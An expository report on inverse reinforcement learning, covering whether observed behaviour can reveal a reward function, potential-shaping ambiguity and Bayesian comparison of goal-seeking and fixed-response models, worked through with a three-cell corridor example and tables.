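# Can behaviour reveal a reward function? Bayesian comparison of models and tests of predicted actions

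## The two questions: does it have a reward, and which one?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and a system optimises it by acting to make the total over time as large as possible. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with the reward and searches for good behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications to helicopter pilots, taxi routes and pedestrians. The largest application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward with 360 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

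Nearly all of this work assumes that there is a reward to find. That is reasonable for a pilot or a commuter, but someone watching an unfamiliar system first has to determine whether it optimises any reward at all or just follows a fixed rule from inputs to actions.

### A cart in a corridor

In a simple example, a cart moves along a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, with a charging point in cell 3. The *state* is the cell the cart is in, and the *actions* are left and right. The *transition rule* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Here the cart always moves one cell in the chosen direction, or stays put if it hits an end wall. The *reward* is 1 for every step that begins in cell 3 and 0 otherwise. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. In this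 example, γ is 0.5. These five parts make up a Markov decision process, the standard setting for IRL. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state.

To say how good an action is, one has to count what it leads to as well as what it pays at once. The usual symbol for this long-run value is Q:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (the expected value, over next states s′, of the best Q(s′, b))

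A cart in cell 3 that keeps pressing right collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 2. From cell 2, moving right gives no reward now and half of 2 afterwards, so its value is 1. Moving left delays the reward, so its value is 0.25.

To predict what the cart will do from its values, an observer also needs a *behavioural model* (sometimes called a planner), an assumption about how a reward turns into a policy. Three such models are in common use.

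The plainest is perfect optimality. If k actions tie for the highest Q in a state, then

π(a | s) = 1/k for each of the best actions, and 0 for the rest.

This model gives any slip probability zero, so a single slip in the record would rule out the true reward.

The usual repair is to allow random errors. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a version in which the system picks one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and errs with probability ε. With n actions in all,

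π(a | s) = (1 − ε)/k for each of the best actions, and ε/(n − k) for each of the others.

Every mistake is equally likely here, whether it costs a great deal or almost nothing. The soft-optimal model drops that feature. In it the agent receives its reward plus a bonus for randomness at every step (the bonus is the entropy of its policy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely). Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the policy that results when the bonus has weight 1:

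π(a | s) = exp(Qsoft(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Qsoft(s, b))

Qsoft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (the expected value, over next states s′, of log Σ_b exp(Qsoft(s′, b)))

The second line is the earlier equation for Q with a smoothed maximum in place of the ordinary one. In the corridor, the three models give these probabilities of pressing right:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q of right | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
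| Q of left | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Optimal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random errors, ε = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Soft-optimal | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

A wrong turn in cell 1 loses little reward, so the soft-optimal cart makes it nearly half the time. This cart's behaviour also depends on the size of the reward. If the charging point gave a reward of 10 instead of 1, the soft-optimal cart would press right in cell 2 more than 99 times in 100, while the other two policies would stay the same.

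Economists derived the soft-optimal formula differently. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the decision-maker always takes the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that the two accounts give the same policy if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, and the randomness bonus has weight 1. This is a first, fairly mild limit on what behaviour can reveal, since under these conditions no amount of it could distinguish an agent that randomises from one that always takes the best action for reasons the observer cannot see.

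### Working back to the reward

Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998) as finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its sensory inputs and of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell formalised the problem for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and gave three algorithms for choosing among them. One use they had in mind was finding the reward that a natural system is optimising.

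Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so behaviour identifies a set of rewards. Arora and Doshi point to the most degenerate member, a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good and any behaviour optimal. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that the sensible output is a probability for each candidate reward, which they calculated using Bayes' rule.

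The rest of this report uses the terms of that rule, which the corridor can illustrate with numbers. Suppose there are only two candidates, a reward for being in cell 3 and a mirror-image reward for being in cell 1. The observer gives each a *prior*, its probability before any data come in, of one half. The cart starts in cell 2 and presses right three times. Under the random-error model with ε = 0.1, the probability of this record is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 for the first reward and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 for the second. These probabilities of the data under each hypothesis are the *likelihoods*. Their average, weighted by the priors, is the *marginal likelihood*, here 0.365. It measures how well the whole class of candidates predicts the record when the observer doesn't yet know which one is right. A candidate's *posterior*, its probability after the data, is its prior times its likelihood,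 divided by the marginal likelihood. For the cell 3 reward it is 0.3645/0.365, or about 99.9%.

Ramachandran and Amir did this for rewards in general. Their prior can encode a belief about the task, for instance that most states have almost no reward. Their likelihood makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(α × Q(s, a)), where α is the observer's confidence that the agent chooses well. The formula looks like the soft-optimal one, but it uses the ordinary Q, with no bonus for randomness, so the two models give slightly different probabilities. With α = 1, the cart presses right in cell 1 with probability 0.56, compared with 0.54 for the soft-optimal cart.

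The posterior contains a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and this constant is hard to compute. The paper's sampling method avoids computing it by only comparing one reward with another, which cancels the constant. The marginal likelihood is part of that constant, and although it isn't needed to infer which reward a system has, it is needed to infer whether the system has one at all.

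In the corridor, a rule with no reward in it, which presses right nine times in ten whatever the cell, gives the record a probability of 0.729, exactly what the cell 3 reward gives. The 99.9% came from comparing two rewards, and it would have been the same if the cart had no reward and only a motor biased to the right. Ramachandran and Amir state as their first assumption that the observed agent is trying to maximise its total reward. Arora and Doshi describe the standard approach as assuming that the observed agent follows an optimal policy and that only the reward is unknown. Orseau and colleagues say that inferring an agent's intentions in this way does not show whether the system should be classed as an agent.

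The premise that behaviour optimises a reward matters in practice because people usually want a reward in order to predict behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The tax has varied so little that past sales could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated what car buyers value and then computed how the same buyers would behave under other taxes. Such a forecast is only as reliable as the assumption that the buyers are optimising something and would keep optimising it after the tax changed.

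### A stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the earlier question through prediction. His *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do next. From the physical stance, one uses its constitution and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores those details and assumes it will work as designed, which is how most people predict what an alarm clock will do. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to act accordingly.

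Orseau and colleagues take three of Dennett's examples and ask whether each is better described as a mechanism or as something with a goal. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain its parabolic path, which Newton's laws give directly. For a thermostat, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally short and, for ordinary purposes, predict the same thing. For a game-playing computer, the goal is the better description. Their example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a high level even with its look-ahead search switched off. Described as a mechanism, the network is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words and predicts a good deal.

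The Go network is the most instructive of these cases because it is a fixed mapping from board positions to moves. The goal description can be the better one even if nothing in the network plans or represents a goal. "Does it have a reward?" is therefore a question about which description predicts the behaviour more simply, and a yes is little evidence of what goes on inside.

Every behaviour fits some reward function, if only the all-zero one, so the existence of a fitting reward is not evidence that a system has one. For example, a reward of 1 for pressing right in any cell makes the always-right cart perfectly optimal, but it only restates the rule "press right". Dennett makes a similar point about the lectern in his lecture room, which can be described as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly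 predicts that the lectern will not move, but it adds nothing, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the desire to fit.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, describes an animal that seeks food in many different ways, each triggered by different sensory inputs. He suggests that a physiological account is unlikely to find anything that these behaviours share and the animal's other behaviours lack, but that the goal of getting food unites them and allows predictions that would otherwise be impossible. An ordinary thermostat has only one input and one switch, so attributing a goal to it unites very little.

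The answer depends partly on who is asking. Orseau and colleagues accept that it varies with the observer's prior knowledge and with how efficiently the observer can use each kind of explanation. Dennett argues that it does not depend entirely on the observer, because anyone can adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts is an objective matter. The two positions are compatible, since the data determine the answer once an observer has specified the candidate descriptions and their prior weights.

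Stating these questions formally requires two kinds of model. An *agent model* describes a system by the reward it optimises. A *device model* describes it by a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, possibly with some randomness. Orseau and colleagues present the device model as the formal counterpart of the physical stance and leave out the design stance. But the thermostat's rule doesn't refer to metal or current, so by Dennett's definitions it looks more like the design stance. The choice of label doesn't affect the calculations.

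Both kinds of model can serve as *generative models*, which assign a probability to the whole sequence of actions, given the inputs. One test compares these generative models. Orseau and colleagues, for example, compute the marginal likelihood of a class of agent models and of a class of device models to see which class made the record more probable. The other test checks whether an inferred reward predicts actions. The version called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) takes the hypothesis that the system optimises that reward and measures how much better than chance it predicts the system's actions.

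## Before fitting: what behaviour in one environment can determine

Some questions about a reward cannot be answered from behaviour, however long one watches. Suppose an observer already knows the transition rule, the discount factor and the behavioural model, and can watch the system for ever. If the system keeps returning to every state, the share of visits on which it takes each action converges to the policy. More data then add nothing, which leaves only the mathematical question of which rewards produce this policy. The reward is *identifiable* if only one does, and *partially identifiable* if several do. In the second case, no algorithm can narrow the set without further assumptions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, separate the inverse problem from the statistical one in this way, and they find that a family of rewards remains even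 when the observer knows the policy perfectly.

### Rewards that explain anything

If the behavioural model assumes perfect optimality, any constant reward, including zero, fits any observed behaviour because it makes every policy optimal.

The other reward function gives the same reward, say 1, for whatever the system does in each state, and 0 for any other action. The observed policy collects 1 at every step, and no policy can collect more. Cao and colleagues allow any positive rewards for the observed actions, but unequal rewards can make another policy better. If the observed action earns 0.01 in one state and 100 in a neighbouring one, an agent may do better to skip the small reward and move.

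These rewards also cause trouble in practice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) shows that a solver given only the optimality constraints may return a constant reward, depending on its objective or how it breaks ties. The paper's remedies use information beyond the observed behaviour. One selects the reward that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse.

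Once the behavioural model includes noise, a constant reward no longer explains any behaviour except uniformly random choice, since that is how a soft-optimal agent with a constant reward acts. A reward function that favours the observed actions still explains them, and does so more exactly than it did without noise.

### An exact reward for every policy

Take any policy that gives every action some probability in every state, and define the reward

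R(s, a) = log π(a | s)

Likely actions cost little under this reward and unlikely ones cost a lot. To see what a soft-optimal agent would do with it, guess that Qsoft(s, a) is also log π(a | s) and put the guess into the equation for Qsoft. The future enters that equation only through

log Σ_b exp(log π(b | s′)) = log Σ_b π(b | s′) = log 1 = 0

The future term vanishes, so the equation reduces to Qsoft = R and the guess satisfies it. The equation has only one solution, so the guess is that solution. The soft-optimal policy is therefore exp(log π(a | s)) = π(a | s), the policy we started with. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) gives this derivation.

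The agent's average reward in any state equals minus the entropy of its policy there, and the bonus for randomness cancels it. Every state is therefore worth zero, so the future doesn't affect which action the agent chooses.

In the corridor, the cart with no reward that presses right nine times in ten can be described as a soft-optimal agent with a reward of log 0.9 = −0.105 for pressing right and log 0.1 = −2.303 for pressing left. Adding a constant to both rewards doesn't change the behaviour here, so rewards of 2.197 for right and 0 for left fit equally well. This is the same empty "reward for pressing right" as before, except that it now also matches the cart's error rate.

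The construction needs every action to have a nonzero probability, since log 0 is not finite. A device that never takes some action is therefore a limiting case. A penalty of about 7 lowers an action's probability to roughly one in a thousand, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. Such a device is still exactly optimal, in the ordinary sense, for a reward function that gives reward only for the actions it takes. If a device's response depends on earlier events, the observer can include that history in the state. So every fixed behaviour can be described as an agent's, and the construction's description is exact when the policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

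It follows that for any device, there is an agent that gives each possible record the same probability as the device does. If the observer considers all rewards, no amount of data from this environment can make the device fit better than the best agent.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for fitting procedures in common use. One of these, behavioural cloning, directly fits the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. For tasks of fixed length, they show that this is the same optimisation problem as a standard form of IRL in which the candidate rewards are β log p, where p runs over the candidate policies and β is the weight on randomness. This equivalence holds for both finite and unlimited data. Conversely, given unlimited data, IRL over a class of rewards is equivalent to choosing the most probable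 policy among those that are soft-optimal for a reward in the class. The difference between fitting an agent and fitting a device therefore lies in which rewards and policies the observer admits and how much prior weight each one gets.

It would be a mistake to conclude that log π is a reward only for devices. The soft-optimal cart from the corridor, which really does have a reward for being at the charging point, has a log π reward too:

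| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging reward, either action | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| log π for right | −0.62 | −0.41 | −0.46 |
| log π for left | −0.78 | −1.09 | −0.99 |

Both rewards produce the same behaviour, but you can't tell from the log π rows that the charger is in cell 3. The highest reward in those rows is for pressing right in cell 2.

### The potential-shaping theorem

The two rewards in the table differ by *potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999 as a way of changing a reward without changing the optimal policy. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and set

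R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of Φ(s′)) − Φ(s)

The agent receives a discounted payment for the potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves.

Two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy in a given environment if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Kang traces this identification result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002), and Cao and colleagues prove it for IRL. The proof is short if we write the soft value of a state as V(s) = log Σ_b exp(Qsoft(s, b)), so that the policy is exp(Qsoft(s, a) − V(s)).

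First, shaping does not change the policy. The solution for the shaped reward is Qsoft(s, a) − Φ(s), which can be checked by substituting it into the equation for Qsoft. Subtracting Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state lowers that state's soft value by Φ(s). The next state's soft value therefore contributes an expected −γΦ(s′), which cancels the +γΦ(s′) from the shaping and leaves −Φ(s) on both sides. Because the values of all actions in a state change by the same amount, their probabilities stay the same.

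Second, nothing else leaves the policy alone. Taking logarithms of the policy and substituting the definition of Qsoft gives

log π(a | s) = R(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of V(s′)) − V(s)

This holds for *every* reward that produces π, so each one differs from log π by a shaping term, with its own soft value as the potential. Any two of these rewards therefore also differ by a shaping term.

For the charging cart, the soft values of the three cells are 1.552, 1.871 and 2.927. Using them as the potential turns the charging reward into the log π reward. For example, the reward for pressing right in cell 3 changes from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × 2.927 − 2.927, or −0.46.

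Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument that makes the result less surprising. The corridor has three cells and two actions, so a reward is six numbers. The policy gives only three independent numbers, because the two probabilities in each cell add up to one. That leaves three numbers free, one for each cell. In general, with n states and k actions, behaviour fixes n × (k − 1) numbers out of n × k, and the n that remain are the values of the states.

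Behaviour shows how the actions in a state compare, but not how good it is to be in that state. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give an everyday example: someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) finds the same limit for policies built on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. The ranking of actions within a state is exact, but comparisons between states are ambiguous. Other kinds of data can determine more. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, note that if a noisily rational person compares fully observed trajectories, the choices fix every trajectory's total reward up to one constant.

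There are two smaller ambiguities. The first is a constant shift. Adding a constant c to every reward is a case of shaping, with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel choices, adds the condition that the agent must not be able to affect how long the episode lasts, because a bonus for every step would otherwise give it a reason to prolong the episode. The second ambiguity is scale, since doubling both the reward and the weight on randomness gives the same policy. The theorem therefore needs the observer to know that weight. Researchers usually set it to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units.

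### What the ambiguity costs in the same environment

As long as the environment stays the same, shaping doesn't change how any two policies compare. When the discounted shaping terms are added up along a path, every later state's potential appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's total from that state by the same amount.

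This allows an observer to compare policies and predict some behaviour without finding the true reward. Van der Laan and colleagues treat log π as the reward and prove that it gives the correct difference in total reward between any two policies. It also correctly predicts what a soft-optimal agent would do if some of its actions became unavailable, for instance after a platform withdrew an option. Both results require that the discount factor and the effects of the remaining actions stay the same.

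How much of this applies depends on the behavioural model. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out the ambiguity exactly for three models: perfect optimality; the *Boltzmann-rational* model, which is Ramachandran and Amir's rule based on the ordinary Q; and *maximum causal entropy*, another name for the soft-optimal model.

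They let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, which introduces a second kind of ambiguity that they call S′-redistribution. Suppose an action leads to either of two cells with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both cells has the same expected value as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other, so the behaviour is the same too. Transitions that never happen can have any reward.

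| Behavioural model | Changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same | What all the remaining rewards agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state | Which policies are optimal |
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximum causal entropy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |

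The two noisy models have the same ambiguity even though they produce different policies. A Boltzmann-rational policy determines how far each action's Q-value is below the highest Q-value in that state, so the shaping argument holds with an ordinary maximum in place of the smoothed one.

Perfectly optimal behaviour narrows down the reward function far less. We can construct rewards with the same optimal actions by assigning any value to each state, then choosing rewards so that each optimal action's reward plus the discounted value of what follows equals the value of its state, while the total for every other action is lower by any amount. These rewards can rank imperfect policies very differently. Skalse and Abate show that the optimal actions do not in general determine the full ranking of policies, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions. Even the set of optimal policies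 cannot be determined if the agent has several equally good actions and always takes the same one, because the observer cannot distinguish a tie from a preference.

An agent that makes mistakes can therefore reveal more about its reward function than a perfect one. The charging cart's near-even split in cell 1 shows that little reward depends on the choice there, whereas a perfect cart would press right every time, however much reward depended on it. But mistakes are only informative in this way if they are rarer when they lose more reward. Under the random-error model they are not, so the ambiguity is the same as for a perfect agent.

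### When the environment changes

The ambiguity matters most for forecasts under new conditions. Cao and colleagues connect such forecasts to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism that a model fitted to people's past decision rules will mislead if a new policy changes those rules. A reward that reproduces the old behaviour is therefore not enough for forecasting.

A two-state example with a discount factor of 0.9 shows why. In state A, the action "stay" gives a reward of 0 and keeps the agent in A, while "go" gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to state B, where it remains for ever and receives 0. Shaping this reward with Φ(A) = 10 and Φ(B) = 0 changes the reward for staying to 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 and the reward for going to 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9. The reward in state B is still 0.

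| | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for "stay" in A | 0 | −1 |
| Payment for "go" in A | 1 | −9 |
| Q of "stay", original rule | 0.9 | −9.1 |
| Q of "go", original rule | 1 | −9 |
| Total from always staying, new rule | 0 | −10 |
| Total from always going, new rule | 10 | −90 |

Under the original transition rule, "go" is better by 0.1 with either reward. An agent with the shaped reward accepts a loss of 9 because going takes it out of A, where it would lose 1 at every further step. Agents with the two rewards behave identically under all three behavioural models that Skalse and Abate analyse.

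Now suppose the rule changes so that "go" leads back to A. An agent with the plain reward should go every time and collect 1 at each step. An agent with the shaped reward should stay, because going no longer gets it out of A. An observer who had watched either agent only under the original rule could not predict which it would do, however long they had watched.

Shaping is only part of the explanation, because Ng and colleagues proved that it preserves optimal policies under *every* transition rule. Their version attaches the shaping rewards to transitions. Going from A to A would then give a reward of 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, which still beats −1 for staying, so the shaped agent would go. The problem in the example arises because −9 is attached to the action "go" wherever it leads. Under the original rule "go" never leads back to A, so the observer has no evidence about the reward for that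 transition, which could be 0, −9 or anything else. This ambiguity is an instance of S′-redistribution.

Skalse and Abate prove this as a general theorem. It covers any behavioural model in which S′-redistribution leaves the policy unchanged, including all three in the table above. For any change in the transition rule, even a tiny one in a single state, there are two rewards that produce the same behaviour before the change and have different optimal policies after it. A stronger version concerns how differently two rewards rank policies, measured from 0 to 1. Whatever policy the observer has seen, the rewards compatible with it can differ by the maximum of 1 under the new rule.

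Skalse and Abate use a slippery grid to explain how a tiny change in the environment can matter so much. Pressing right moves the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any of the three rightward moves and −1 for any leftward one. Suppose another gives −1 for a step straight right and 2 for each right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Under both, pressing right yields 1 on average, pressing left yields −1, and pressing up or down yields 0, so the agent behaves the same way. If the grid stops being slippery, an agent with the first reward function heads right and an agent with the second heads left. A smaller change in slipperiness needs more extreme reward values to produce the same reversal, but the theorem doesn't limit their size, so such reward functions always exist.

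A change in the discount factor has a similar effect, as long as the agent's actions affect where it goes. Suppose an agent can reach its destination directly or by way of a stop, and we raise the reward for reaching the stop by 90 and lower the reward for leaving it by 100. At a discount factor of 0.9 the two changes cancel, because 0.9 × 100 is 90. At 0.8 they add 10 to the value of the detour. Increasing both amounts in proportion can make this distortion outweigh everything else in the reward.

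These worst-case results show that behaviour in one environment cannot guarantee transfer, but they do not show that transfer usually fails. Most people would guess the plain reward in the two-state example, and they would often be right to, but that guess depends on a belief about which rewards are likely. Skalse and Abate likewise say of their own framework that stronger guarantees may be possible if the true reward probably has low complexity and the algorithm looks for such rewards. New data can also help, since behaviour under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant.

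### Assumptions that single out one reward

Economists have long dealt with the ambiguity by *normalisation*, which means adding an assumption that picks one reward from the set. The most common is the anchor-action assumption, that one action has a known reward, usually zero, in every state. In a model of shopping, the anchor might be buying nothing.

The anchor supplies exactly the missing numbers. If "left" pays zero everywhere, the formula for log π gives one linear equation for each state,

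V(s) = −log π(left | s) + γ × (the expected value of V(s′) after left)

and the solution determines the rest of the reward. In the corridor it works out to a payment of 0.5 for pressing right in cells 2 and 3, and nothing otherwise. This reward reproduces the charging cart's behaviour exactly. It is also wrong, because the true reward pays 1 in cell 3 for either action, so the assumption about "left" was false there.

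No amount of data from the original corridor would reveal the error, but rewiring the controls would. Suppose pressing left moves the cart right and pressing right moves it left. An optimal cart with the charging reward goes to cell 3 and keeps pressing left to stay there. With the normalised reward, it leaves the charger and moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 for ever, collecting 0.5 each time it presses right in cell 2.

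Van der Laan and colleagues extend the method to any assumption that fixes the average reward of a reference policy in each state. Exactly one reward function in the set satisfies each such assumption. Anchoring an action corresponds to a reference policy that always takes that action, and making the rewards in each state sum to zero corresponds to one that chooses uniformly at random. The averages could also come from outside data, such as a separate dataset of directly recorded rewards, which would be a much better reason for an assumption than convenience.

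Other recent work chooses a reward by different criteria. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) targets the least-squares reward in the set and studies how accurately demonstrations can estimate it. Shehab and colleagues consider rewards that may change over time, where the ambiguity is worse because it arises afresh at every step. They look for the reward that switches as rarely as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, keeping a single reward for as long as one can explain the policy, and they prove that it finds the minimum number of switches. They justify this by Occam's razor, which is reasonable, but the preference for fewer switches is the observer's, and the behaviour neither supports nor contradicts it.

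Behaviour can, however, contradict the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying such rewards when the agent is soft-optimal, and the shaping formula explains these conditions. Shaping can turn one state-only reward into another only if, in each state, the expected potential of the next state is the same for every action. In cell 1 of the corridor, left leads to cell 1 and right to cell 2, so these two cells must have equal potentials. In cell 2, left leads to cell 1 and right to cell 3, so cells 1 and 3 must also have equal potentials. The potential is therefore the same everywhere and shaping can only add a constant to the reward, so an observer who can assume a state-only reward will find the charging point.

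The assumption is not always enough. On a ring of four numbered cells where every move goes to a neighbour, the agent is on an even-numbered cell at every other step whatever it does, so a bonus for even-numbered cells would not change its behaviour.

In the corridor, the state-only assumption also restricts which policies are possible. The log-odds of pressing right (the logarithm of the probability of right divided by the probability of left) equal γ times the difference in soft value between the cells to which the two actions lead. For any state-only reward, the log-odds in cell 2 are therefore the sum of those in cells 1 and 3. The charging cart satisfies this rule, since 0.16 + 0.53 = 0.69. The cart that presses right nine times in ten has log-odds of 2.2 in every cell, but the rule would require 4.4 in cell 2, so no state-only reward makes a soft-optimal agent behave like that. Given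 enough data, an observer who admits only such rewards could therefore reject the agent description of this cart. But the observer would also reject a soft-optimal agent with a reward for pressing right, so the rejection would only rule out goals that consist in being in particular cells.

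## Comparing goal-seeking and fixed-response models by Bayes' rule

For any fixed rule, there is some reward that fits it, so a good fit can't show that a system has a goal. Bayes' rule also takes account of how much probability a class of models assigned to behaviour that never happened. It compares two classes using the *Bayes factor*, the marginal likelihood of one class divided by that of the other.

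Simon McGregor's *The Bayesian Stance* (2017) counts a system as an "as-if" agent when its effects on its surroundings are roughly the decisions that some theory of rationality would recommend. McGregor, timorl and Virgo quote and build on this paper in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024). McGregor's 2017 criterion checks how well behaviour matches an ideal, but it doesn't compare the description of the system as an agent with a rival description.

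Oesterheld's *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) uses Bayes' rule to attribute preferences to patterns of cells in a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. It does this because a utilitarian who wants to add up everyone's welfare in such a world must first work out which patterns have preferences and what those preferences are. Each candidate utility function is a hypothesis about why the pattern is there. Its likelihood is the probability that a roughly rational chooser with that utility function would have picked this pattern. Patterns that serve a goal equally well share the probability, so if there are a thousand of them, each gets at most a thousandth, and finding one is weak evidence for the goal. The prior gives little weight to complicated utility functions, especially those tailored to the pattern.

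Oesterheld has no separate class for things without goals. A meaningless pattern is supposed to end up with a constant utility function, which values every outcome equally. Orseau and colleagues added a competing class for such things in *Agents and Devices*, which grew out of a 2016 workshop that McGregor organised.

### The two mixtures

Their method builds one *mixture*, or weighted average, of device models and another of agent models. Each mixture gives the recorded actions a marginal likelihood, M_d for devices and M_g for agents. With a prior of one half for each class, Bayes' rule gives

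P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

The results are easier to read as negative log likelihoods, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities with the sign reversed. They are measured in nats, and lower is better. A difference of 1 nat means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the model with the lower value, and a difference of 6.9 nats means about 1,000 to 1.

The test world is a grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. The system can move up, down, left or right, and the experimenter chooses its path.

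A device in this world responds to two things, the kind of cell in front of it (wall, empty or one of the four balloons) and its own last action. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 contexts. A device without randomness is a table with one action for each context, and there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, such tables. The mixture also covers devices that respond randomly. It gives each context its own set of action probabilities and treats all possible sets as equally likely beforehand. Averaging over them gives a closed formula:

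M_d = the product, over contexts c, of (A − 1)! × (T_c1! × T_c2! × … × T_cA!) / (T_c + A − 1)!

Here A is the number of actions, T_ci is the number of times the system took action i in context c, and T_c is the number of visits to that context. The formula is equivalent to predicting one step at a time. On each visit to a context, the predicted probability of an action is the number of times the system has already taken it there plus 1, divided by the number of earlier visits plus 4. The first prediction in a new context is 1/4 for every action, and a consistent response soon becomes predictable. An unvisited context contributes a factor of 1, so unused rows of the table do not affect the result.

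The agent mixture has one member for each balloon. The reward is 1 for reaching that balloon and 0 for everything else, and the observer solves the resulting decision problem to find the best actions in every cell. The agent follows the random-error model, with an unknown error rate ε between 0 and 1. Averaging over all error rates with equal weight gives, for a goal u,

π_u = (the product of 1/k over steps where the action was a best one) × (the product of 1/(A − k) over the other steps) × T⁺! × T⁻! / (T + 1)!

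where k is the number of actions that tie for best at that step, T is the number of steps, and T⁺ and T⁻ are the numbers of steps with and without a best action. The two products come from the random-error model, and the last factor comes from not knowing the error rate. M_g is the average of π_u over the four goals.

Suppose a system takes 25 steps to a balloon, and each step is the single best action available. Both products are then 1 and the last factor is 1/26, which lowers the log-likelihood by ln 26 = 3.3 nats. Not knowing which of the four balloons the system was heading for lowers it by up to another ln 4 = 1.4 nats, for a total of about 4.6. Each step where two actions tie for best lowers it by a further ln 2 = 0.7 nats.

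### Running in circles, by hand

The first path in the paper goes round a small circle for 25 steps. The cell ahead is always empty, so the context depends only on the last action, and the system always responds to a given last action the same way. The system therefore visits four contexts, 6, 6, 6 and 7 times respectively.

For a context with 6 visits and one consistent response, the device formula gives

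3! × 6! / 9! = 1/84

which is also what the step-by-step predictions give, 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 × 6/9. For 7 visits it gives 3! × 7! / 10! = 1/120. The negative log likelihood of the whole path is therefore

3 × ln 84 + ln 120 = 13.29 + 4.79 = 18.08 nats

The paper prints 18.01, which looks like a misprint for 18.08. It also gives 37.48 nats for the agent mixture and a difference of 19.40 between the two, and 37.48 − 19.40 = 18.08.

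No model in which the system seeks a balloon fits the path nearly as well as a device does. A system going round in a circle moves towards any given balloon about half the time and away from it otherwise, so a goal-seeking model fits only with a high error rate. The odds in favour of a device are about 270 million to 1.

### The other paths

Orseau and colleagues report these scores, in nats, with the hand-calculated value for circling:

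| Path | Devices | Agents | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.08 | 37.48 | Device, by 19.40 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, by 6.85 |
| Detour to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, by 11.49 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, by 25.46 |
| Changing goals, with one fixed goal per agent | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device, by 27.66 |
| Changing goals, with switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, by 34.18 |
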